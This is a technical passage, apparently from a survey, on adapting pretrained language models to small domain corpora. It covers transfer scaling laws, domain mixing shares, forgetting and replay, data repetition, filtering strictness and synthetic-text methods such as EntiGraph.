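A developer who mixes a small corpus into general text must pay to train on the general text. Continuing to train a published model, such as one from Meta or Alibaba, avoids most of that cost. The corpus then limits how far the model can adapt to the domain, but not how many parameters it has. The developer picks one of a few published sizes and inherits the model's tokeniser and whatever the model learned from its original text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a corpus of 50 million tokens would support a model of only 2.5 million parameters, but a developer can use the same corpus to adapt a model with 8 billion.

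Developers usually call further training "continued pretraining" when it uses large amounts of running text, and "fine-tuning" when the new text is limited or consists of example questions and answers. In both cases the model still learns to predict the next token.

### How much domain text pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pretraining in units of text. They trained models on Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on English. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They call this amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed

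$$D_{\text{transferred}} = 19{,}000 \times U^{0.18} \times N^{0.38}$$

Here U is the amount of Python in characters, not tokens, and N leaves out the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

The formula gives about 140 million characters for a 40-million-parameter model trained on 300,000 characters of Python. The figure measured directly from the loss curves was closer to 300 million, or 1,000 times the amount of Python the model was trained on.

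Pretraining multiplies a large corpus by much less than a small one, because ten times as much Python raises the transferred amount by only about 50%. The table applies the formula to a model with 1 billion parameters. The last column uses the constants for models pretrained on half English and half programming languages other than Python.

| Python available (characters) | Worth of English pretraining (characters) | Corpus multiplied by | Multiplied by, with other code in pretraining |
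|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 million | 600 | 2,100 |
| 10 million | 910 million | 92 | 260 |
| 100 million | 1.4 billion | 15 | 33 |

A likely reason is that pretraining mostly teaches the model what English and Python have in common, such as the wording of comments and function names. The model would have learned these things from a larger Python corpus anyway.

With a fixed amount of Python, pretrained models also kept improving as they got larger, while models trained from scratch stopped improving beyond a certain size. In the formula, increasing the parameters tenfold has about the same effect as increasing the corpus a hundredfold.

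Pretrained models also need fewer passes over a very small corpus. On 100,000 tokens, they reached their lowest loss in one-fifth to one-half as many passes as models trained from scratch. The difference disappeared on large corpora.

Pretraining can hurt performance when specialised text is plentiful. Models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python, and the pretrained versions never caught up. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and did not investigate whether better training settings would fix it. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, adapted 130 single-language models from multilingual ones and also identified points beyond which training from scratch works better than adapting a model. A developer with a scarce corpus is unlikely to reach such a point.

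The constants in the formula apply only to Python, and Hernandez and colleagues kept settings tuned for training on English from scratch. For their smallest corpora, training ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise.

### Choosing the model to adapt

Whether a larger starting model or more domain text helps more depends on how unusual the text is. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments with models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They used 12 kinds of text and 300,000 to 30 million tokens of each. The lowest loss on the domain text followed

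$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}\,U^{\beta}}$$

with different constants for each domain. Because the two factors multiply, the exponents give the effect of doubling either one on the part of the loss above E:

| Domain text | Doubling the parameters | Doubling the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | −12% | −3% |
| Abstracts of medical papers | −11% | −1% |
| Mathematics exercises | −4% | −12% |

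The mathematics exercises look very different from web pages, so a general model has learned little about them and needs more examples. A law publisher working with court opinions, or a hospital working with medical abstracts, could expect to gain more from a larger starting model than from a somewhat larger corpus. However, a model can have a low average loss and still lack particular facts, so a publisher that needs it to cover particular judgments still has to collect them.

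When building a model for a small language, it probably helps to start from one already trained on a related language. Longpre and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models on pairs of languages and measured how much each language helped or hindered the other. On average, languages hindered each other less if they shared a script or belonged to the same family. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. These results come from training on both languages together, so they are only indirect evidence about adapting an existing model.

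Even an ideal starting model would still benefit from training on domain text. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a scaling law and extends it to unlimited pretraining text to estimate the most that pretraining could help with a task. Once the benefit from pretraining is close to that limit, a developer gains more by collecting domain text than by waiting for a better general model.

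### The domain share in continued pretraining

Developers often mix general text into continued pretraining so that the model keeps its general abilities. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, fitted a law for choosing the domain share h. They continued training Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, on code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine, using nine different shares. The domain loss followed

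$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,h^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(h+\epsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

The last term penalises a low domain share, and the small constant ε keeps it finite when the share is zero. The factor h^η makes a longer run reduce the loss more when the domain share is high. For any fixed share, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. The loss on general text has the same form, with the general share in place of h.

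With both laws, a developer can limit how much general ability the model loses and find the highest domain share that stays within that limit. Que and colleagues tested this on the 1.8-billion-parameter model, with chemistry as the domain and 10 billion tokens of training. They allowed the general loss to rise by 3%, and the law gave a domain share of 92.4%. When they trained the model, its general loss rose from 2.860 to 2.945, just within the limit.

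They also looked for the share that gives the lowest domain loss when the domain text is limited. With 5 billion tokens of music text, the law gave 73.2%, for a total of about 6.8 billion training tokens. The measured losses were:

| Domain share | Total tokens (billions) | Loss on music |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 0.749 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.745 |
| 73.2% | 6.8 | 0.731 |
| 80% | 6.3 | 0.740 |

A little general text helped, but a lot made the model slightly worse at music despite the longer run. This differs from training on a mixture from scratch, where the general text has to teach the model the language. The exact optimum is not certain to three digits, because the loss was already 0.739 at a share of 71%, and a difference that large between neighbouring shares looks partly like noise.

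A developer cannot use the D-CPT law to choose the number of training passes, because Que and colleagues had enough text in every domain to avoid repeating any.

### Forgetting

When a developer trains a model only on domain text, its loss on general text rises, which researchers call forgetting. In the experiments by Bethune and colleagues, the general loss after fine-tuning followed

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + \frac{A\,U^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

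Here p is the fraction of general text in the fine-tuning mixture. Forgetting increases with the amount of domain text and decreases with model size, probably because a smaller model has to overwrite more of what it learned earlier to fit the domain text.

In the formula, adding general text to the fine-tuning data has the same effect on forgetting as enlarging the model. With 1% general text in the mix, a model adapted to court opinions forgets as much as a model with 3.6 times as many parameters would without it. For mathematics exercises, the equivalent is 92 times as many parameters. The next table gives the rise in loss on general text that the fitted constants imply after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens.

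| Model | Domain text | No general text | 1% general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | Mathematics exercises | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| 41 million parameters | Court opinions | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | Mathematics exercises | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | Court opinions | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that mixing in 1% general text is enough to prevent forgetting. This is roughly true in most of these cases, but the smallest model still forgets noticeably when it is trained on court opinions. Adding general text hardly changed the lowest loss on the domain, though the model took more steps to reach it.

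### Replay that improves the domain itself

Mixing general text into fine-tuning, often called replay, can also make the model better at the domain. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tested this with 150-million-parameter models. Each model trained on about 4 billion tokens, with only 4 million unique tokens from the target domain (mathematics, code or instruction-following examples). They first tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for ordinary fine-tuning. They then added general web text to the fine-tuning stage and shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same.

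They report each gain as a saving in domain text. A saving of 1.5 times means the developer would otherwise need 1.5 times as much domain text to reach the same loss.

| Change | Instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay in ordinary fine-tuning | 1.87× | 1.49× | 1.09× |
| One continuous learning-rate schedule instead of two | 2.77× | 6.37× | 9.92× |
| Replay added to the continuous schedule | 2.06× | 1.85× | 1.53× |
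| Replay and some domain text earlier in the run | 4.80× | 2.49× | 1.53× |

The first two rows compare with ordinary fine-tuning, and the last two with the continuous schedule in the second row.

The largest gains for mathematics and code came from the learning rate schedule, not from replay. Developers normally lower the rate almost to zero before they publish a model, so anyone who fine-tunes it has to raise the rate again. In the continuous schedule, the rate stayed high until the model reached the domain text and fell only during the last tenth of training. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to publish a version of each model from before the rate is lowered.

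They suggest that replay helps because it reduces a brief instability at the start of fine-tuning and because a model can easily overfit a few noisy examples. Bethune and colleagues also saw small improvements on scarce domains, but they used at most 5% general text.

Kotha and Liang then tried replay on versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. With 200 million tokens of Basque, replay raised accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%. For a model learning to navigate websites from recorded demonstrations, replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% from a baseline of 32.9%. Replay requires more compute, since a run with half general text takes twice as many steps to cover the same domain text. Kotha and Liang expect replay to help most when the original training text contained little from the domain.

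### Repetition and ensembles in continued pretraining

Kim and colleagues, whose ensembles reduced the need for text in training from scratch, also tested their methods on an existing model. They took Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and a collection of 73 billion tokens of mathematical web text, but allowed themselves only 4 billion of those tokens. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests:

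| Training on mathematics text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| The same tokens in smaller batches | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches and repeated passes | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of two such models | 38.8% |
| Ensemble of four | 40.4% |
| Ensemble of eight | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

Kim and colleagues report this as a 17.5-fold saving in text. Repetition accounts for little of that saving. A single model trained repeatedly on the 4 billion tokens scored well below a model trained on all 73 billion, and only the ensembles of four and eight models beat the latter. Those ensembles need four or eight times as much computation to run.

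The saving may also be smaller than the baseline makes it look. Smaller batches alone added nearly four percentage points when training on 4 billion tokens. The 73-billion-token model was trained without them and might have scored higher with them.

Strong weight decay helped a lot when training from scratch, but it did not help when starting from an existing model, perhaps because it also erodes what that model has already learned.

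### A current example: IndustryLLM

Alibaba's *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a much larger scale. The developers wanted a model for industrial purchasing, where buyers describe parts in informal shorthand and suppliers list them in technical terms. They started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token, and continued its training on about 100 billion tokens:

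| Text | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| National standards and technical archives | 5 |
| Records of transactions and buyers' enquiries | 10 |
| Industrial web pages | 25 |
| General text | 60 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the 40 billion domain tokens would be enough to train a model of about 2 billion parameters from scratch. The continued pretraining took roughly 1.8×10^21 FLOPs, counting only active parameters, which is about 1% of the compute used to train BloombergGPT.

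Bethune and colleagues recommend 1% general text, far less than 60%, but their domain corpora had at most 30 million tokens, and in their formula forgetting increases with the amount of domain text. A developer with more than a thousand times as much domain text has good reason to use more general text, though nobody has established that 60% is the right amount.

The Alibaba team measured the effect of continued pretraining by giving the original and adapted models the same final training on example answers. The adapted model turned 3.0 percentage points more buyers' requests into exactly correct structured queries (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 3.9). In a live trial, the new purchasing system raised sales by 4.25% and cut response times from 6 or 7 seconds to 1.5, but the trial compared whole systems, so other changes could explain much of the improvement.

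### Many passes over a few reasoning examples

Fine-tuning on worked solutions can tolerate far more repetition than training on ordinary text. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long step-by-step solutions written by other models. They kept the number of training steps at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. The table gives average accuracy on two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

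| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

On the individual tests, Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher with 128 passes over 400 examples than with one pass over 51,200. The gains stopped once a model had memorised its examples almost perfectly, and the smallest model then became much worse. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest using accuracy on the training tokens to decide when to stop training. Stopping when validation loss began to rise, as is usual, would have been too early because the test scores were still improving.

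Part of the explanation is that the models had to learn to finish their answers, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. Olmo3-7B finished in 24% of attempts after one pass and 89% after 32. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones, which also suggests that the models were learning how to work through problems more than they were learning facts. A hospital that wants a model to learn the contents of its guidelines therefore has little reason to expect 400 pages to work as well as 50,000.

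More examples can still help if the developer can run more training steps. With 16 passes over solutions from a good teacher model, accuracy rose from 26% for 400 examples to 36% for 1,600. With solutions from a much weaker teacher, accuracy stayed at 21%.

### The case for including domain text earlier

All these methods leave the domain text until the end. In 2026, researchers tested including some of it from the start. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text, with or without a small share of domain text mixed in. The domains were symbolic music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, with 300 million tokens of each. They then fine-tuned every model on the same domain text until its validation loss stopped falling. They also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model that had seen only the general text.

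| Domain | Reduction in loss from early inclusion | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to the 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75× | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56× | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40× | 23% |

For proofs, the smaller model that had seen domain text early beat a model three times its size. Early inclusion also reduced forgetting, because the models had less to learn during fine-tuning. Replaying 10% general text during fine-tuning improved the models that first saw the music at that stage, but they remained worse than the early-inclusion models without replay.

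The smaller model costs more to prepare, because the developer has to pretrain it, but less to run. The researchers estimate that its total cost becomes lower after about 1 trillion tokens of use. A hospital with a few hundred users may never process that many tokens.

The comparison also leaves out the option most developers have, which is to download a model with far more general training. The 3-billion-parameter model was trained on only 200 billion general tokens, whereas Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion. A developer who pretrains a model to include domain text early usually gives up most of that general training. The results are therefore more useful to companies that already train their own general models than to those that download one.

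To predict when a repeated domain corpus starts to do harm, the researchers split the validation loss into the training loss and the gap between the two:

$$L(D) = \underbrace{C + A\,D^{-a}}_{\text{training loss}} + \underbrace{G\,D^{\,g}}_{\text{gap}}$$

Here D is the number of pretraining tokens, including general text. As D increases, the training loss falls and the gap grows. Most of the constants depend on the domain share. The law, fitted to runs with up to 5% music, correctly predicted that a run with 10% would begin to overfit after about 70 billion tokens. By then the model had made about 23 passes over the music, close to the 15 to 20 that Sedova and colleagues found best in their German mixtures. The best share falls as the run gets longer. After fine-tuning, a 5% share gave a lower loss than a 2% share up to about 280 billion pretraining tokens, and a higher loss beyond that.

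Including the specialised text early in training helps less, or not at all, when the corpus is too small for the length of the run. With 30 million tokens of music, early inclusion helped in a run of 40 billion tokens, but the advantage shrank or disappeared in runs of 120 billion or more. In a 200-billion-token run, it worked better to add the music only in the last 20 billion tokens, where a 1% share meant about seven passes through the corpus. With 3 million tokens of music, the same plan meant 67 passes, and the model overfitted.

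The gain was also smaller when the general text already resembled the domain. In a separate test on translation from English to Japanese, the gain fell from about 5% to 2% as the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining rose from 0.1% to 10%. Kotha and Liang's results do not quite fit this pattern. Code was the least familiar of their three domains because it had been filtered out of the general text. Yet including code early gave no benefit beyond replay, while including mathematics or instructions early did.

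Developers who do their own pretraining also have to decide when to specialise. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) trained a general model, copied it and specialised each copy on one of 16 topics. As the total budget grew, the best plan spent more tokens on general training, but those tokens made up a smaller share of the budget. Larger models needed more general training before specialisation was worthwhile. These topics had plenty of text, so the best plan for a scarce corpus could be different.

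### Passes, languages and stages together

For a language with little text, a developer can repeat the text, mix in another language and change the mixture during training. Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada (2024, revised 2026), in *M^3 Scaling Law*, combine all three choices in one formula. They trained models from scratch on Japanese, Indonesian or Swahili, with English as the plentiful language. Some runs used one mixture throughout, and others raised the share of the scarce language in a second stage.

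Their full formula discounts repeated text and oversized models, much as the effective-data formula does. It then multiplies the loss by a factor that depends on the domain share, which here means the share of the scarce language:

$$\text{one stage: } h^{-0.102} \qquad\qquad \text{several stages: } h_f^{-0.102}\left(\frac{h}{h_f}\right)^{-0.043}$$

Here h is the average share over the whole run and h_f is the share in the final stage. These exponents come from Japanese runs without repetition. If Japanese makes up 10% of the training tokens and the developer spreads it evenly through the run, the loss is 26% higher than for a model trained on the same number of tokens, all in Japanese. If the developer saves all the Japanese for a final stage without English, the loss is about 11% higher.

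The share of Japanese in the earlier stages hardly mattered once the average and final shares were fixed. This is encouraging for anyone adapting an existing English model, because adaptation amounts to running only the last stage. The early-inclusion experiments showed a benefit, but they added passes over the domain text during pretraining and did not hold its average share fixed.

Akimoto and colleagues used the formula to find the best training plan for each combination of compute and corpus size. With enough text, the best plan was to train on the scarce language alone. When the corpus was smaller than a threshold that depended on the compute budget, two-stage training with English was best. A constant mixture was never best in the combinations they tested, though they trained only one model for each setting.

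The best number of passes depended on the ratio of the corpus size to the compute-optimal amount of text for the same compute. The number that works best in a smaller trial should therefore also suit the full run if the ratio is the same. If the compute-optimal amount of text grows roughly with the square root of compute, as in the Chinchilla results, developers can keep the ratio the same by running the trial with one tenth of the corpus and one hundredth of the compute.

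## Enlarging the corpus with looser filters, related data and synthetic text

All the methods so far treat the number of unique domain tokens (U) as fixed, but developers can often increase it. Quality filters reject much of the text that developers collect, and a looser filter would keep more. Developers can also add related material, such as computer code or text in another language, or have a model write new text based on the documents they own.

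### How strict the filter should be

A quality filter usually scores every document and keeps those above a threshold. A strict threshold leaves better text but less of it, so the model trains on the same text more times. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova and colleagues measured this trade-off with models of about 100 million parameters. They mixed web pages from one band of quality scores with unfiltered web text, and measured the loss on the high-quality examples that the scoring program was based on. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.33 with pages from the 90th to the 99th percentile and 2.80 with the top 1%, which held only 26 million tokens.

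The experiment's design probably exaggerates the gap, because the smallest share of selected text the team tried was 10%. In a run of 30 billion tokens, that means about 115 passes over the top 1%. A share of 2% would have meant 23 passes and probably a lower loss.

The best threshold also depended on the length of the run and on how much text there was to filter:

| Tokens in the top 1% | Best band early in training | When the 90th–99th percentile band overtook it |
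|---|---|---|
| 26 million | 95th–99th percentile | After about 5 billion training tokens |
| 132 million | 95th–99th percentile | After about 14 billion |
| 264 million | 95th–99th percentile | Not within 30 billion |

When the team cut every band to about the same size, the strictest one always gave the lowest loss. Lower-scoring pages therefore help less per token and are worth adding only when there are too few better pages.

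The threshold moves because repeated text loses value. A developer should admit the next grade of text once a first pass over it teaches the model more than another pass over the best grade. Suppose a token of the next grade is worth 40% as much, the figure from the InfoLaw fit, and repeats lose value as in the effective-data formula. With R* = 15, the switch comes after 1 + 15 × ln(1/0.4), or about 15 passes. With the lowest refitted R*, it comes after about 8. These estimates are rough because the constants come from different experiments, but they explain why a developer with compute for three passes should filter more strictly than one with compute for thirty.

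Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, made this argument first for models that match images with captions. In their formula, the error after n examples is

$$y = a\,n^{b} + d \qquad b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

The exponent b is negative and sets how fast the error falls. Its magnitude halves with every τ repeats of the data, and starts out larger for better data. From a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, a popular filter kept about 10%. After training on 128 million examples, counting repeats, models using the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher on an average of 18 tasks than models using the whole pool. Beyond 450 million examples, or about 35 passes over the filtered set, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results.

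Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found the same reversal in language models. They compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the tokens. The unfiltered text gave the lowest loss for models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough passes. For a 15-million-parameter model, four of the five filtered versions still gave lower loss than the unfiltered text after 100 billion training tokens.

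The larger the pool of text, the more passes a model needs before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion to beat a standard filter. They estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text on their full web archive of 240 trillion tokens at about 10^30 FLOPs, roughly a thousand times the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra. A specialist corpus is small enough for this effect to matter at ordinary compute budgets.

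They also added deliberately damaged text. Documents with their words in random order lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion training tokens, except when the damaged text was eight times the size of the original corpus. Shuffling preserves information about which words occur together, so garbled passages in scanned collections such as Kocur's may still be worth keeping.

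False statements are more dangerous than noise, because a model trained repeatedly on a wrong fact will learn it. In a small check of web pages related to exam questions, Mohri and colleagues found that pages supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one. That ratio may not hold for a hospital's archive, which could contain many superseded guidelines.

### Evidence for strict filters

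Other experiments support strict selection. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 12.6 billion parameters on either one pass over a large web collection or ten passes over its best tenth. The best tenth gave higher scores on 22 tasks, provided they raised the weight decay. The largest model scored 0.489 after ten passes with the usual weight decay, 0.523 with twice as much, and 0.550 after a single pass over fresh text of the same quality. They suggest raising weight decay with the square root of the number of passes.

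Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, report a similar result for German. They trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens:

| German text | Unique tokens | Passes | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web pages | 100 billion | 1.0 | 34.4 |
| Coherent, informative and educational pages | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Pages from another team's filter | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

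The last row shows that a strict filter is useful only if it picks the right documents. The tests include many factual and school science questions, so they also favour a filter that selects educational pages.

These results are compatible with the case for looser filters. Fang and colleagues and Aynetdinov and colleagues trained on the larger collection for only one pass, so they did not test it under heavy repetition. Mohri and colleagues repeated both collections until the loss stopped improving. Fang and colleagues expect that with far more compute than text, a few passes over the looser collection would beat heavy repetition of the strict one.

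A developer still cannot look up the right filtering threshold. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) tested several thresholds across model sizes and training lengths and found no clear trend with compute after accounting for noise between runs. A hard threshold is also unnecessary. When text was limited, Fang and colleagues got their best results by including the best documents several times and weaker ones less often.

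### Code and text in other languages

When looser filters do not yield enough text, a developer can add a different kind of text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens and replaced part of the English with Python code. The average score on 19 language tasks did not fall until code made up more than half of the data, after which it fell quickly.

The team concludes that code can double the useful data, and that four passes over the doubled corpus would be about as good as having eight times as much unique text. The eightfold figure comes from multiplying two separate results. The average may also hide losses on some tasks, because two of the 19, one on reasoning and one on turning structured data into sentences, improved sharply as soon as the team added code. The tests measured general language ability, so they give little reason to expect that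 Python code would replace missing clinical notes or contracts.

For a language with little text, the obvious supplement is English. In *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2024) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens, 5% of them German. They had only 250 million unique German tokens, so the model made about 20 passes over them. On German versions of six question sets, this model did as well as one trained on 5 billion unique German tokens. When the English pages were chosen for their educational value, the model did as well as one trained on about 10 billion unique German tokens, 40 times as many as it had.

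The equivalent is imprecise because scores barely changed once a model had 10 billion German tokens to train on. The questions were also translated from English tests, which may favour a model that learned its facts from English.

Higher-quality English text improved results in German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish but not in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. For Japanese, Chinese text worked better than English. Choosing English pages on topics close to the test questions raised German scores by about 2%, while filtering for quality alone raised them by less than 1%. A law publisher that needs supplementary text might therefore do better with legal news than with well-written pages on general topics.

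Even with the added English, the small German corpus limited how much a larger model helped. Enlarging the model from 1.3 to 2.7 billion parameters improved German scores only slightly with 250 million German tokens, and by twice as much with 1 billion.

Seto and colleagues also translated the English pages into German with small translation programs. Training on the weakest program's output gave about the same scores as training on real German, and two better programs gave scores about 1% higher. The tests were also machine-translated, which may partly explain these results. Unlike rewording the German corpus, translation can add facts that the corpus lacks.

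### Rephrasing and EntiGraph

The simplest way to generate text from a small corpus is to have a language model rewrite each document several times. A developer writes a few prompts, such as requests for an easy, a medium and a difficult version, and runs each prompt repeatedly with some randomness so that the wording varies. The new model then trains on these versions.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tested this on 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. They generated 38 million tokens of rewrites and stopped there because each further batch helped less, which they attribute to a lack of variety. Rewrites of a textbook all follow its order and emphasis, so they vary less than a textbook, a set of lecture notes and a forum discussion that present the same theorem.

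Their alternative, EntiGraph, forces the generator to vary what it writes about:

1. A model reads a document and lists its main entities, such as people, places and concepts.
2. The program picks two or three entities from the list.
3. The model reads the document again and describes how those entities are related in it.
4. The program repeats the last two steps for other pairs and triples, and collects the descriptions into a new corpus.

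The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of entities. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, about 350 times as many. They then continued training Llama 3 8B on this text for two passes, with some general text mixed in. The table gives accuracy on 4,609 four-choice questions about the documents.

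| Model | Without access to the documents | With access |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after training on the original text | Below 39.5% | Not given |
| Llama 3 8B after training on EntiGraph text | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

For the Llama models, access means that a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the question. GPT-4 received the whole document.

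Repeating the original text did not help, even though the team tuned the number of passes and the share of general text. But the comparison did not use equal compute. Two passes over the EntiGraph corpus cover as many tokens as 700 passes over the original, and that much repetition would have given far worse results. The table also shows that searching the documents helps more than training on generated text, and combining the two works best. A hospital that wants a model to answer questions about its own guidelines should probably build the search first.

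### New information or new wording

Yang and colleagues think that EntiGraph rearranges the knowledge in the corpus instead of adding to it. A document may relate A to B in one place and B to C in another. A model trained on the document learns both relations but may fail to connect A with C. A generated passage can state that connection directly.

They describe this with a simplified model in which the documents contain relations between V entities. Each possible relation is present with probability p = λ/V, so each entity has about λ stated relations. Each generated passage takes two entities at random and adds the link between them if a chain of stated relations connects them. After t passages, the share of all pairs that the model knows is approximately

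$$\text{Acc}_t \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu_k\,(1-a_k)^{t}\right)$$

Here C is the share of pairs that some chain connects. The sum runs over groups of those pairs, where μ_k is the share of pairs in group k and a_k is the chance that one passage adds a given pair from that group. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and finally levels off near p + C. With two stated relations per entity and many entities, C is about 63%. The other 37% of pairs cannot be deduced from the documents, so rearranging the documents cannot supply them.

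The formula closely fits the measured accuracy, which was still rising at 455 million tokens, but it leaves out the prior knowledge of the generator, GPT-4. Without seeing the documents, GPT-4 answered 51% of the questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 39%, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4's prior knowledge. That knowledge cannot explain all of the improvement, because the trained Llama model scored higher than GPT-4.

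Kim and colleagues trained their generators only on the student's own corpus, and the generated text still lowered the loss, so their distilled models are clearer evidence that synthetic text can help without outside data.

Synthetic text can add knowledge from outside the corpus, which suits some projects but not others. A medical model may benefit from drug information in text generated by a larger general model. For a historical model such as TypewriterLM, a modern generator would introduce the hindsight that its developers want to exclude, so they would need a generator trained on the same old books.

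Developers also should not count generated tokens in full when they use U to choose a model size. A corpus of 455 million tokens generated from 1.3 million source tokens still contains roughly the same facts as the source, plus whatever the generator added.

### Synthetic text against more passes

Adding synthetic text usually means training for longer, which can improve a model by itself. *Synthetic Data for Veterinary EHR De-identification* (2026) separates the two effects for a small model that marks names and other identifying details in veterinary records. When adding synthetic text also added training steps, the score rose from 0.83 with no synthetic text to 0.87 when half the text was synthetic and 0.89 when 90% was. When the number of steps was fixed, the score peaked at half. The best share could differ for a language model, since this is a labelling task, but the two effects can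 be confused in any comparison where the amount of training varies.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) compared repeated text with synthetic text in corpora of 20 billion tokens each. One corpus contained 10 billion tokens of web text twice. Another combined 10 billion tokens of web text with 10 billion that Llama 3.1 8B had written as continuations of partial web documents. The continuations gave only a limited improvement over repetition. A second pass over the same text is worth nearly as much as new text, so two passes are hard to improve on.

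In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), synthetic text did better than 20 passes over the corpus, again with compute held equal. According to the effective-data formula with R* = 15, 20 passes are worth about as much as fresh text 12 times the size of the corpus, so this baseline leaves much more room for improvement. Twenty passes may also be more than the best number for a large model without strong weight decay. A fair test for a small corpus would compare synthetic text with repetition, using the best number of passes and well-tuned weight decay.

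Two methods try to make generated text more useful. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, which adapts the generator to the model being trained. The model trains until its loss is no longer lower than the best loss from the previous two passes. The developers then adjust the generator with rewards for good writing, faithfulness to the source and usefulness to the model at that point, and add a new batch of generated text to the corpus. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) proposes joining several generated versions of a document into one long document, and reports that adding versions then improves results more than it does when they are kept separate.

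### Errors and loss of variety

A generator can invent facts, and a model trained on its text may learn them. EntiGraph reduces this risk by showing the generator the source document each time it writes. Yang and colleagues tested this by asking their models to summarise the articles from memory. GPT-4 split each summary into single claims and compared them with the article. As the summaries got longer, the model trained on the original text made many more false claims but added hardly any important true ones. The EntiGraph model added important true claims with only a small increase in false ones, at about the level of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In a smaller test, it also made fewer false claims than a model trained on rewrites.

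These counts measure errors in the finished model's answers, not in the 455 million generated tokens, and GPT-4 both generated the tokens and judged the answers. A developer in medicine or law would need specialists to check a sample of the generated text.

Generated text also tends to be less varied than human writing, because the generator favours common phrasings and may skip rare cases. The evidence that this harms training is indirect. Accuracy rose more slowly with added rewrites than with added EntiGraph text, although both came from the same documents. In the distillation tests by Kim and colleagues, which give the clearest figure, leaving out the real text raised the student's loss by 0.64.
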